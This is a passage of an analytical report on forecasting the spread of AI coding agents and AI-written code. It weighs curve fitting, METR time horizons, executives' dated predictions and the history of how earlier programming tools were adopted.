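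*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fits a curve to solar panel installations and puts the ceiling at 118,600, only 6% above the 112,086 already in place. It infers that growth is close to saturation. That may be correct, but a fit of this kind would give a similar ceiling even if the market still had years of growth ahead. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to early data missed later quarters by 47% on average, because those data did not yet show the curve's S shape. A model of individual households' decisions missed by 16%.

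The error can go in either direction. When late adopters give a curve a longer tail than the Bass model allows for, estimates of the ceiling tend to start too high and fall as more data come in, according to *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*.

Some forecasters are more optimistic. Theodore Modis, a consultant who has worked with logistic curves for decades, describes in his section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) how he and Debecker fitted 35,000 curves to simulated data and tabulated the errors. Modis uses these tables in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) to give the ceiling on world energy use a margin of ±14%, at 90% confidence, from data covering 62% of the curve. For a series on American oil that covers 85% of its curve, *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives a margin of ±2.8%,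 at 95% confidence.

To use such tables, however, a forecaster has to know how much of the curve has already happened. That depends on the ceiling, which is the number the forecaster is trying to find. GitHub's 40% is two fifths of the way to a ceiling of 100% but two thirds of the way to a ceiling of 60%. The tables are also based on the assumption that the process is logistic.

Forecasts in Modis's own field have gone wrong after fitting decades of data. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) examined about 300 cases of one energy source displacing another. They adopted Fisher and Pry's assumption that a substitution which has progressed by a few percent will run to completion, and wrote that "only two points" were enough to fit each curve. From data for 1900 to 1920 they reconstructed the next half-century with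 an error of about 7%. Yet the shares of coal and natural gas had been drifting off their curves since the mid-1960s. Advocates of the model expected the drift to correct itself, but it grew, and Modis now calls the old picture "unquestionably no longer valid". Fisher and Pry had warned that a new technology may be locked out of some parts of a market.

Lilien and colleagues recommend setting the ceiling from outside evidence, such as a survey of what people intend to buy, and using the sales data only to estimate p and q. Modis advises trying several fits and favouring the one with the highest ceiling, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit. Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and suggest treating them as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect an abrupt slowdown. For GitHub,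 twice the current level is 80%, so an analyst whose software gives that ceiling, with a midpoint in September 2026, should suspect that the method produced the result before reporting that growth has peaked.

An estimate that is too low is especially harmful when the forecast is used to plan rules. It moves the predicted adoption date later, or removes it altogether, which makes the governance window look longer than it is.

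### Forecasting from what agents can do

Another approach starts from what agents can do instead of how much they have been used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks, normally six times each. For each agent, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which that curve crosses 50%. Human working time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

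GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then compares horizons across successive models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time over the whole record at about 196 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from The Information showing that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and that pace continues, agents will manage half of month-long tasks (160 hours) two doublings later, around the end of June 2027.

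An adoption forecast also needs estimates of how long the work behind a typical pull request takes a person and how soon companies hand over work that agents can do. O'Laughlin and colleagues treat the horizon as the main limit on adoption, so that each doubling opens up more of the market. But the horizon no longer seems to limit adoption for everyday changes. The refund fix at the invoicing company might take a programmer an afternoon, far less than 40 hours, yet in September people apparently still started more than half of all pull requests, and something other than task length must explain a good part of that share.

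One explanation is that succeeding half the time isn't good enough for a company that has to check and repair the failures. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a program can grade most of them, whereas a company's engineers deal with customers, old decisions and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test graded it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. If such weaknesses persist, they would lower the ceiling on adoption even if the horizon kept doubling.

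The measure also has technical problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time can hide uneven progress. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), correcting an error in METR's statistical model lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. METR's earlier set of tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concede in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is still becoming more difficult.

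METR declines to fit a logistic curve to the horizons because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would yield "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Forecasts from the exponential trend have also been wrong, but they were too low, whereas sceptics expected them to be too high. Early in 2026, a METR employee calculated that the trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the same forecaster called those software forecasts "much too conservative". By November the horizon had reached a working week, about twice the earlier figure, though part of the difference may come from the new tasks.

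### Expert panels and prediction markets

Forecasters can also use people's judgment. An expert panel combines the estimates of several specialists. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that would pay $1 sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. Neither method needs a long series of data, but both depend on participants knowing something that past figures don't contain, such as a large bank's plan to lift its ban on agents.

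Prediction markets have a mixed record. The *Forecasting* review cites several studies in which they predicted elections well, but most of the tests on sport that it covers found the prices inefficient. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found that the value individuals considered most likely tracked the latest observation, even for forecasts seven or eight weeks ahead. If people did the same for a share that doubles in five months, their forecasts would be consistently too low. Asking people to answer on a logarithmic scale distorted their forecasts in a different way, by stretching the upper end.

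Comparison with past cases seems to improve forecasts. The review describes a study of large construction projects in which 69 people with some expertise forecast better when they worked through similar projects than when they relied on unaided judgment. The advantage grew when they pooled their comparisons in groups.

A prediction market also needs a published number to settle bets. The question "Will agents start more than 60% of GitHub pull requests in September 2027?" would work if GitHub keeps reporting the figure. A bet on the AI-written share of commercial software could not be settled, because nobody publishes that share.

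### From pull requests to products on sale

The missing share is also the starting value for a curve of commercial software. Suppose it was only 25% in September 2026 because of old products. At GitHub's growth rate and with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach 50% in early March 2027 and 90% in early February 2028, both three and a half months later than on the pull-request curve. If undetected agents had instead raised the share to two thirds, it would already have passed 50%. On a curve this steep, even a large error in the starting share shifts the forecast by months, while an error in the growth rate or the ceiling can shift it by years.

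Customers receive only the changes that reviewers accept. If agents write 40% of pull requests, and reviewers merge 60% of those and 80% of the rest, agents account for only a third of merged changes. Each merged change then waits for a release. If the wait is always three months, every point on the curve shifts three months later. If the wait grows as agents produce more code for the same reviewers, the curve for released code also rises more slowly.

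A forecast of the average share of code written by AI also doesn't show how AI use is spread across products. An average of 50% could mean that half of every product's new code is AI-written, or that half the vendors use agents for everything and the other half don't use them at all. A rule that applies product by product would affect these two markets very differently. The Bass model would be a more natural choice than a curve of pull requests for forecasting how many vendors will have moved most of their coding to agents, because each vendor makes that move roughly once. The model would need a yearly count of such vendors for at least four years.

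The ceiling for commercial software may differ from the one for GitHub, but outside evidence could help set it. If contracts or safety rules required people to write the first draft of a fifth of all new commercial code, the ceiling could be no higher than 80%, and adoption could not reach 90% until those requirements changed.

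## Dated forecasts and how they have turned out

Executives and analysts have also forecast dates for the spread of AI-written code, usually in a sentence or two and without showing a calculation. Two of the dates below have passed, and two more fall at the end of December 2026.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 |
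| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 |
| March 2025 | Kevin Scott, Microsoft | AI generates 95% of code | 2030 |
| 2025 | Gartner | Vibe coding produces 40% of new enterprise software | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Gartner | 40% of enterprise applications contain AI agents | End of 2026 |
| February 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Claude Code makes over 20% of daily commits | End of 2026 |

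All four organisations earn money from the subject. Anthropic and Microsoft sell coding agents, Gartner sells technology advice to companies, and SemiAnalysis sells research on AI companies to investors.

### Amodei's 90%

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. The "may" makes the second forecast weaker than the first, but people who repeat it often leave the word out. Amodei also said that a programmer would still have to decide what an application should do and how to design it.

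Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole industry, he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked the claim after six months and found it nowhere near true, based mainly on surveys and on statements by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote a quarter to a third of their code. Better evidence has since come from GitHub, which detected agents behind 17% of pull requests in March 2026, when the second deadline arrived. Even if AI's true share was three times that, it was only about half.

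Amodei has defended the forecast by applying it to only some companies. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

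### Which code counts at Anthropic

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined this narrower claim in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He charitably applied Amodei's forecast to Anthropic alone and still concluded that it had not come true.

The answer depends on which lines are counted. Greenblatt counts lines merged into a codebase that colleagues use or Anthropic might deploy, provided they come from the sort of work the company's employees do or might otherwise have done. He leaves out code that models produce during training, synthetic data (material AI generates for training), and scripts run once and thrown away. He does count code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a quick web page for browsing experiment results, because an employee could have written it.

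On this basis he put the company-wide share at around 50%, with a minority of teams at about 90%. He thought the share would probably be closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including single-use scripts. His figures rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check them. He urged the company to publish an official number and explain how it was calculated.

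Greenblatt judges the miss fairly generously. He reads Amodei's "three to six months" as a central guess of about four and a half months, which would imply roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and about a one-in-three chance of missing the deadline. He objects more to Amodei's calling the forecast "absolutely true" afterwards.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines a week, all written by hand. The engineers then get an agent, keep writing 1,000 lines a week, and have it add 9,000 lines of dashboards and extra tests. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the engineers write as much as before and the product has hardly changed. Greenblatt thinks such easily produced, low-value code raises the AI share at Anthropic, where staff also have reasons to use Claude as much as possible, to learn what it can do and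 to test it as a product. He guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

The extra lines of code can work perfectly well and still be unnecessary, so careful review does not guarantee a large gain. One reader would have expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that Anthropic's reviewers would not let so much poor code through.

Anthropic has since reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude's share of merged code was above 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Its stock-market filing puts Claude's share of code contributions above 90% in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). This figure deserves more trust than a remark in an interview because companies can be sued over false statements in such filings. If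 both figures use the same unit, Anthropic probably reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast. Greenblatt had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which was much closer than Amodei's forecast but may also have been slightly too early.

The filing also reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the 90%. If Claude wrote 90% of that code, people wrote the remaining tenth, which would be about four and a half times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024, when people still wrote nearly all the code. People have not become that much faster at writing code, so either Claude's share of lines is nearer 98%, or the 90% measures something other than lines, or other tools wrote much of the code counted as human.

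Anthropic doesn't present these volumes as gains in productivity. It reported an eightfold increase for a typical engineer in the second quarter, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The median respondent among 130 research staff it polled in March 2026 said its best model let them produce about four times as much, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Claude's role looks much smaller when measured by the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that it "leads". The company put that share at 26% in September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

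### Claude Code's share of commits

O'Laughlin and colleagues forecast in SemiAnalysis that Claude Code would grow from 4% of public GitHub commits to more than 20% of "all daily commits" by the end of 2026. They left the word "public" out of the 20% figure, but outsiders can count only public commits. The article also promotes SemiAnalysis's paid financial model of Anthropic and argues that Anthropic would dramatically outgrow OpenAI, so Claude Code's rapid growth was part of the firm's sales pitch. To their credit, they also admit that they had recently been wrong about Microsoft's revenue.

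With less than four weeks to go, the forecast looks almost certain to fail. Claude Code signed 3.8 million public commits in the week of 23 November, according to the December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). Nobody has published the total for all public commits that week. If it was still 57.8 million, Conffab's March figure, Claude Code's share was 6.6%. But the total has almost certainly grown, since Tom's Hardware reported a sixfold rise in all GitHub commits over a year. If public commits grew as fast as the platform's total did between April and September, Claude Code's share was about 1.2%.

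The forecast was probably wrong even if Claude Code's commits were undercounted. Amplifying's estimates can vary by up to 40% between runs, but adding 40% to the November count gives a share of only 9.2%, even when divided by March's total. To reach 20% of that total, Claude Code would need 11.6 million commits a week, which would mean two thirds of its public commits were unsigned.

O'Laughlin and colleagues based the forecast on "the current trajectory", which soon flattened. Claude Code signed 2.6 million commits in one week in mid-March. Amplifying (2026) counted 2.5 million in one week in mid-August, and its figure for late October was 3 million. These counts are hard to reconcile with the sixfold rise in agent pull requests that GitHub recorded between March and September. Signed commits may have become a worse measure of agent use during the year.

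The forecast would have been close if it had been about pull requests. Claude Code's mark was on 17.5% of the public pull requests opened on 30 November, and on 19.4% of those Amplifying sampled for its November edition. All agents together had already passed 40% on GitHub's broader count in September. The forecast was not far off as a rough guide to how much agents would matter by the end of 2026.

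These counts also have problems. In the December edition, weekly pull requests from Copilot's agent fell by 99% in four weeks, to 170, and those from Google's Jules fell from about 23,000 in late October to 9. A counting fault seems a better explanation than a real decline, since two agents from different companies are unlikely to have disappeared in the same month. Amplifying, however, describes Copilot's decline as real.

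### Software that contains agents

Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise applications, meaning software for organisations, would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The forecast concerns what a product does for its users. Gartner's example is a security program with an agent that scans network traffic and starts a response to threats. The invoicing company's product would count towards the 40% only if it contained such an agent, for example one that follows up with late payers, regardless of whether engineers or coding agents wrote the code.

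In a separate forecast, Gartner predicts that vibe coding techniques and tools will create 40% of new enterprise production software by 2028. Only this forecast is about AI-written code, though it's easy to quote the earlier one as evidence for it because both come from Gartner and give the same figure. The newer forecast could also cover more software than it seems to, because an application might qualify if an agent drafted a few of its screens.

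Gartner's forecast for 2026 will be hard to score. The announcement first gives a figure of 40% and later "up to 40%", which would be correct even if the true figure were 10%. Gartner complains that people mislabel simple assistants as agents, but it doesn't specify how an outsider should tell them apart or which applications to count. It tells software executives that they have three to six months to settle their agent strategy, and refers clients to a longer report.

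### 95% by 2030

The projection that AI will generate 95% of code by 2030 often appears without attribution, as in the Infosecurity Magazine article. It goes back at least to March 2025, when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made it in a podcast interview. According to TechSpot, Scott quickly added that AI would not do the whole job of software engineering and that "authorship is still going to be human". He described AI as another layer of abstraction between the programmer and the machine.

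Scott still considers a person who directs an agent to be the author. This makes his 95% forecast less dramatic, because it could hold even if engineers specified and reviewed every change. Infosecurity Magazine left out his point about authorship.

If Scott meant new code, his date of 2030 may be too late. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, agents' share of GitHub pull requests would pass 95% in February 2028. If he meant all code in use, 2030 looks far too early.

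### Earlier predictions of programming without programmers

The consultant James Martin's 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers* argued that office staff could build many of their own systems with fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes a result, such as a list of overdue invoices by region, and leaves the steps to the computer. Some of this happened. SQL, which works in a similar way, is still the standard language for querying databases, and spreadsheets let office workers do calculations that had once needed a programmer. But companies kept hiring programmers, who mostly used languages that required them to specify the steps.

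In the 1980s, vendors promised that computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools would turn an engineer's diagrams into working code. Martin co-founded the company that became KnowledgeWare, one of the leading vendors. In 1992 the researcher Chris Kemerer reported that a year after companies introduced CASE tools, nobody was using 70% of them, and only 5% were in wide use.

Low-code platforms, which let people assemble applications on screen from ready-made parts, have done better commercially. In 2019 Gartner forecast that they would account for more than 65% of application development activity by 2024. But "activity" has no obvious unit, and there is no public count that shows whether the forecast came true.

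Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, explained in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) why such tools kept disappointing people. In his view, the hard part of software is working out exactly what it should do, and a better way to write it down doesn't remove that difficulty. He also forecast that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and that forecast held up.

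Brooks's argument still applies to much of what engineers do, but coding agents are more flexible than the older tools. A CASE tool or low-code platform handled a limited range of programs, and a company had to commit to it. Agents write code in ordinary programming languages, so a company can use one for a single change and write the next by hand.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

AI has often gained abilities sooner than forecasters expected. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By November 2026 the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week, so AI has very probably reached that milestone more than a year early. The METR employee's forecast for the end of 2026 was too low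 by a factor of about two, although it was made less than a year ahead.

Gartner underestimated how quickly programmers would adopt AI coding tools. In April 2024 it forecast that 75% of enterprise software engineers would use AI code assistants by 2028. In the 2026 JetBrains survey, 90% of professional developers were using coding agents, a more advanced tool, every week. Not all of the respondents work for large companies, but programmers still seem to have passed 75% about two years early.

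Sellers' forecasts aren't always too optimistic either. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that AI might be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person days by the end of 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. The first forecast had come true by November. Greenblatt's longer forecast, from October 2025, is still open. His median date for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, though he thought it could plausibly happen before 2029.

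No expert panel or prediction market seems to have published a dated forecast for the AI-written share of commercial software. The closest questions are about what AI can do, and a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve but still overestimate how fast its share of the industry's code will grow.

### Why forecasts of AI's share run early

The forecasts whose dates were too early were mostly about AI's share of everyone's work, whereas those whose dates were too late were about what AI could do or how many people would use it. An engineer can start using an agent in an afternoon, but for AI to write 90% of an industry's code, nearly every company has to hand over nearly all of its coding, including the parts it trusts AI with least. A forecast for commercial software also depends on this harder change. However, this pattern comes from only a handful of forecasts,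 and people tend to remember the boldest ones.

Vague wording makes early forecasts hard to disprove. In October 2025, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was false for the industry, apparently false for merged code at Anthropic, and true for some Anthropic teams. He and his critics could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether he was right.

Sellers have an interest in predicting early dates, but even an honest seller would tend to predict dates that are too early, because the people around them adopt the product first. O'Laughlin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that it produced "pretty much 100%" of his team's code. For that team, the second half of Amodei's forecast came true earlier than he predicted.

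Anthropic's figures show roughly how far ahead such a company is. Greenblatt estimates that AI was writing about half of its merged code in October 2025. On the logistic curves fitted to GitHub's data, agents' share of pull requests reaches half between mid-November and late December 2026, 13 or 14 months later. Anthropic took about 11 months to go from half to 90%. If agents' share on GitHub rises at the same pace, it will reach 90% in late 2027, more than two years after Amodei's first deadline. This comparison mixes merged lines with first drafts of pull requests, and the October 2025 date is one outsider's estimate. Vendors with old products and cautious customers will probably take longer.

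## How long earlier programming tools took to spread

Software companies have adopted many new programming tools since the 1950s, and usage figures exist for some of them. These figures give a rough idea of how long ordinary vendors might take to adopt coding agents, but they vary widely. Within 19 months of its release, the FORTRAN compiler was producing more than half of the code on the computers it ran on. Eleven years after C++ went on sale, only about 17% of organisations were using the style of programming it supported.

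### The 17-year estimate

The best-known estimate of how long a new idea in software took to become common practice is 17 years. It comes from *Software Technology Maturation*, a 1985 paper by Samuel Redwine of the Institute for Defense Analyses and the software consultant William Riddle, who also wanted to know what could shorten that time. The US Department of Defense worried at the time that better methods were reaching its projects too slowly.

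*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) lists the 17 technologies whose histories were gathered in an earlier study, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s. Some were products, such as the Unix operating system, and others were ways of working, such as structured programming (building a program from orderly blocks instead of letting it jump from place to place). The list also included formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), models for estimating costs, and a US Air Force regulation. Pfleeger finds the results interesting but objects that the definition of "technology" was too loose to make the cases comparable.

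Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six stages and looked for the year each stage began. *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006) later applied the same stages to software architecture, the study of how to organise the main parts of a large program. Its dates show how the stages overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Software architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Researchers explore ideas and frame the problem | 1985–1993 |
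| Concept formulation | A research community settles on compatible ideas | 1992–1996 |
| Development and extension | People try early applications and generalise the approach | 1995–2000 |
| Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers use it on real problems and write training material | 1996–2003 |
| External enhancement and exploration | Outsiders use it too, and evidence of its value grows | From 1998 |
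| Popularization | Vendors sell and support it, and the number of users grows | From 2000 |

A technology took an average of 17 years to become ready for popularization, with a range of 11 to 23 years. Once the technology had been developed, the remaining wait averaged 7.5 years. Pfleeger counts the 17 years from concept formulation, while Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, counts them from basic research, which can start several years earlier.

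The 17-year count also ends before a technology reaches half of its users, because Redwine and Riddle place the milestones of use by 40% and by 70% of the community within the popularization stage. By Locklear's account, only six of the 14 case studies had reached that stage by 1985. If the average covers only those six, it leaves out the slowest cases and is too low.

On the other hand, the sample included broad fields such as knowledge-based systems, which take longer to mature than a single tool. It also included standards, which were slow because the technology had to mature before people could write guidelines for it. That matters to anyone planning rules for AI-written code.

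Researchers have cited the 17-year figure far more often than they have tested it. Locklear reviewed the works that cite the study and found only a few that applied its stages to new cases, including spreadsheets and robot software. Shaw and Clements concluded that software architecture had developed "pretty much right on schedule", since it took 15 years to go from basic research to popularization. But they dated the stages from published work and already knew the figure they were comparing their result with. They also left out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s, and counting from that work would have roughly doubled the time.

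The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense, published a similar figure. In *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition*, Fowler and Levine (1993) call the move from research into practice "normally a 20-year process", though a footnote restricts this to radical innovations. Coding agents could be radical or incremental, depending on how a company uses them. An engineer who has an agent fix the refund bug works much as she did before, but a vendor that has agents write most of its code and reorganises its staff around review has changed much more. Fowler and Levine borrow a model in which people can adjust to new skills and procedures within weeks, while changes to a company's structure or strategy take months to plan and implement.

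Redwine and Riddle warned that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others. They wrote that a tool spreads quickly if it meets a need people already feel, extends something they already use and is simple to work with. It spreads more slowly if it has a high cost or if experienced people are reluctant to change methods that have served them well. Without training or committed managers, it may not spread at all.

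### Buying a tool and using it

The date of adoption also depends on whether adopting means acquiring a tool or deploying it. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) plotted the cumulative number of companies in the same population that had acquired a tool and the number that had deployed it, and called the difference between the two curves the assimilation gap. The longer a typical buyer takes to deploy the tool, the larger the gap.

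Suppose 100 companies sell invoicing software. Three years after a new programming tool comes out, 50 have bought it and 10 use it in their projects. After eight years, 80 have bought it and 50 use it. A forecast that relied on sales to estimate when half the companies would use the tool would be five years too early, even if it predicted every later sale correctly.

Fichman and Kemerer measured the gap between purchase and use for three innovations. It was very large for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, and smaller but still significant for fourth-generation languages and for relational databases, which store data in linked tables. They expected large gaps where a tool becomes more valuable as more companies adopt it, and where companies have to learn a lot before they can use it. The first condition gives companies a reason to buy early, expecting others to follow, and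 the second delays their use of what they bought.

CASE tools required a lot of learning, which helps explain why companies left most of them unused in the first year. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) argues that teams often did worse on their first project with a new tool than they would have with the old one, and that managers who expected an immediate gain gave up before any benefit arrived. One trade publication told companies to plan for half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and gains of 30–50% after that. Other estimates of the time to break even ranged from about six months to more than two years, and no published data could settle the question.

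The gap between buying a tool and using it can also close. Mithani and Ravichandran (2010), in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*, simulated a market in which companies at first buy a tool because others have bought it, and later learn from those who use it well. The gap widened and then narrowed. They expected it to peak sooner for a tool with a large advantage over the old one, and later for a complex tool. This result is simulated rather than measured, but it fits the history of relational databases, which most companies eventually learned to use.

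Coding agents also seem to have a gap between how widely they are used and how much of the work they do. In the JetBrains survey, 90% of professional developers used one every week, but agents started only a little over 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026. Because the monthly price is low, a company can easily pay for accounts that its engineers barely use. Company purchases can also understate use, since an engineer may pay for an agent herself without telling her employer. That would have been unusual with CASE tools, which were expensive and covered whole projects.

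### Fast and slow cases

The following four tools have some usable data, though the counts use different units.

| Tool | Start | Reached half | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | April 1957 | By November 1958 (19 months) | Machine instructions at sites with an IBM 704 |
| Git | April 2005 | 2014 or 2015 (9–10 years) | Programmers in surveys |
| Cloud hosting | 2006 | Not by 2023 (17 years) | EU companies that buy any cloud service |
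| Object-oriented programming | 1985 | Not by 1996 (11 years) | Organisations that actively use it |

Before FORTRAN, most programmers wrote out a computer's instructions almost one by one. John Backus and his team at IBM designed a language closer to algebra, along with a compiler, a program that translated it into machine instructions. In a 1957 paper, they described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days.

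In late 1958, Backus reported that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the IBM 704 computers equipped to use it. This is the closest historical counterpart to the AI-written share of new code, because it measures how much of the code a machine produced. IBM supplied the compiler to 704 customers at no separate charge. The compiled programs ran nearly as fast as handwritten ones, which overcame sceptical programmers' main objection. But the figure covers only about 60 sites, all with the same model of computer, and much of their work was the kind of scientific calculation that FORTRAN suited best.

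Linus Torvalds wrote Git, the version-control system on which GitHub runs, in April 2005 to manage changes to the Linux operating system. Many companies then used Subversion, which keeps a project's history on a central server, whereas Git gives every programmer a full copy. In surveys of people who used the programming tool Eclipse, about 13% named Git as their main system in 2011, and 43% named Git or GitHub in 2014. In a 2015 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 69% of respondents used Git. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the timing of Git's spread is approximate.

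Git was free and needed no new hardware, but those advantages don't guarantee quick adoption. A team that shares a repository has to switch together, move its history across, adjust its automated checks and learn new commands, which beginners often find confusing. GitHub, which opened in 2008, gave teams a stronger reason to switch.

**Cloud hosting.** Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. In 2014, RightScale, which sold software for managing cloud services, reported that 87% of the organisations it surveyed used a public cloud. That year Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 19% of EU companies with at least ten employees bought any cloud service, often just email or file storage. Eurostat's figure was 45% in 2023. RightScale surveyed people already interested in the cloud, and surveys by sellers of AI tools tend to have a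 similar bias.

New companies could rent servers from their first day. Older ones had already bought their own machines, and to move a running system they had to change the software, retrain staff and satisfy customers or regulators about where the data went. Similarly, new projects in public repositories are much more likely than old ones to show traces of agents.

**Object-oriented programming** groups data with the operations that act on it, so that an invoice in a program, for example, includes the code to calculate its own total. The idea goes back to the language Simula in the 1960s, but C++, on sale from 1985, brought it to many more commercial programmers. *An Exploration of the Diffusion of Object-Oriented Systems Development* (Johnson and Satzinger, 2000) cites a 1996 estimate that 17% of organisations were actively using the approach. A 1994 forecast had put the figure at 80% by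 2001. The usual explanations for the slow start were that the approach was hard to learn, the tools were immature and nobody could verify the promised benefits.

Johnson and Satzinger also surveyed 150 developers about what made them want to adopt the method. A developer's own receptiveness mattered most, well ahead of expected benefits, while colleagues and supervisors had little influence. The result is partly circular, because they measured receptiveness by questions such as how driven a person was to use the method, and adoption by how strongly that person intended to use it. It is also weak evidence about companies, where a manager can order a change that the programmers dislike.

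Object-oriented programming became standard in business software, helped by Java, which Sun Microsystems released in the mid-1990s. ADTmag's *IS languages* (2001) reported that, despite Java's early acceptance, companies moved gradually from evaluating it to pilot projects and then to production systems. Older languages also stayed in use. MacDonell's *Software Development, CASE Tools and 4GLs* (1993) surveyed just over 750 organisations in New Zealand and found that newer development products had spread widely, but COBOL, a business language from around 1960, was still relatively widely used.

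These cases seem to differ mainly in how much a company had to change at once. A programmer could write her next calculation in FORTRAN and leave every existing program alone. Git required a decision by the whole team, object-oriented programming required a new way of designing software, and cloud hosting required companies to move systems that customers were using.

### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

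Economists have measured the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) more carefully than the spread of most programming tools. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, modelling their questions on US government surveys about computers and the internet. They measured adoption from the first mass-market product for personal computers (the IBM PC in 1981) and generative AI (ChatGPT in November 2022). For the internet, they used 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic.

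In a survey conducted less than two years after generative AI's starting date, 39% of respondents used it. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the PC had reached about 20% after three. In a follow-up survey in August 2025, generative AI use was at about 55%. Roughly half of American adults were online by 2000, five years after the internet's starting date. Half of households owned a computer by then, 19 years after the IBM PC came out, although owning a computer is a stricter test than having used one.

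Generative AI's lead over the PC was much smaller at work. About 28% of workers used it for their jobs in August 2024, compared with 25% who used a PC at work in 1984. Bick, Blandin and Deming also estimated that generative AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours, so nearly all work was still done without it.

The comparison also favors generative AI, which in a sense spread quickly because the PC and the internet had spread first. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, without a monitor or a disk drive. ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that people already owned, over an internet connection they already paid for.

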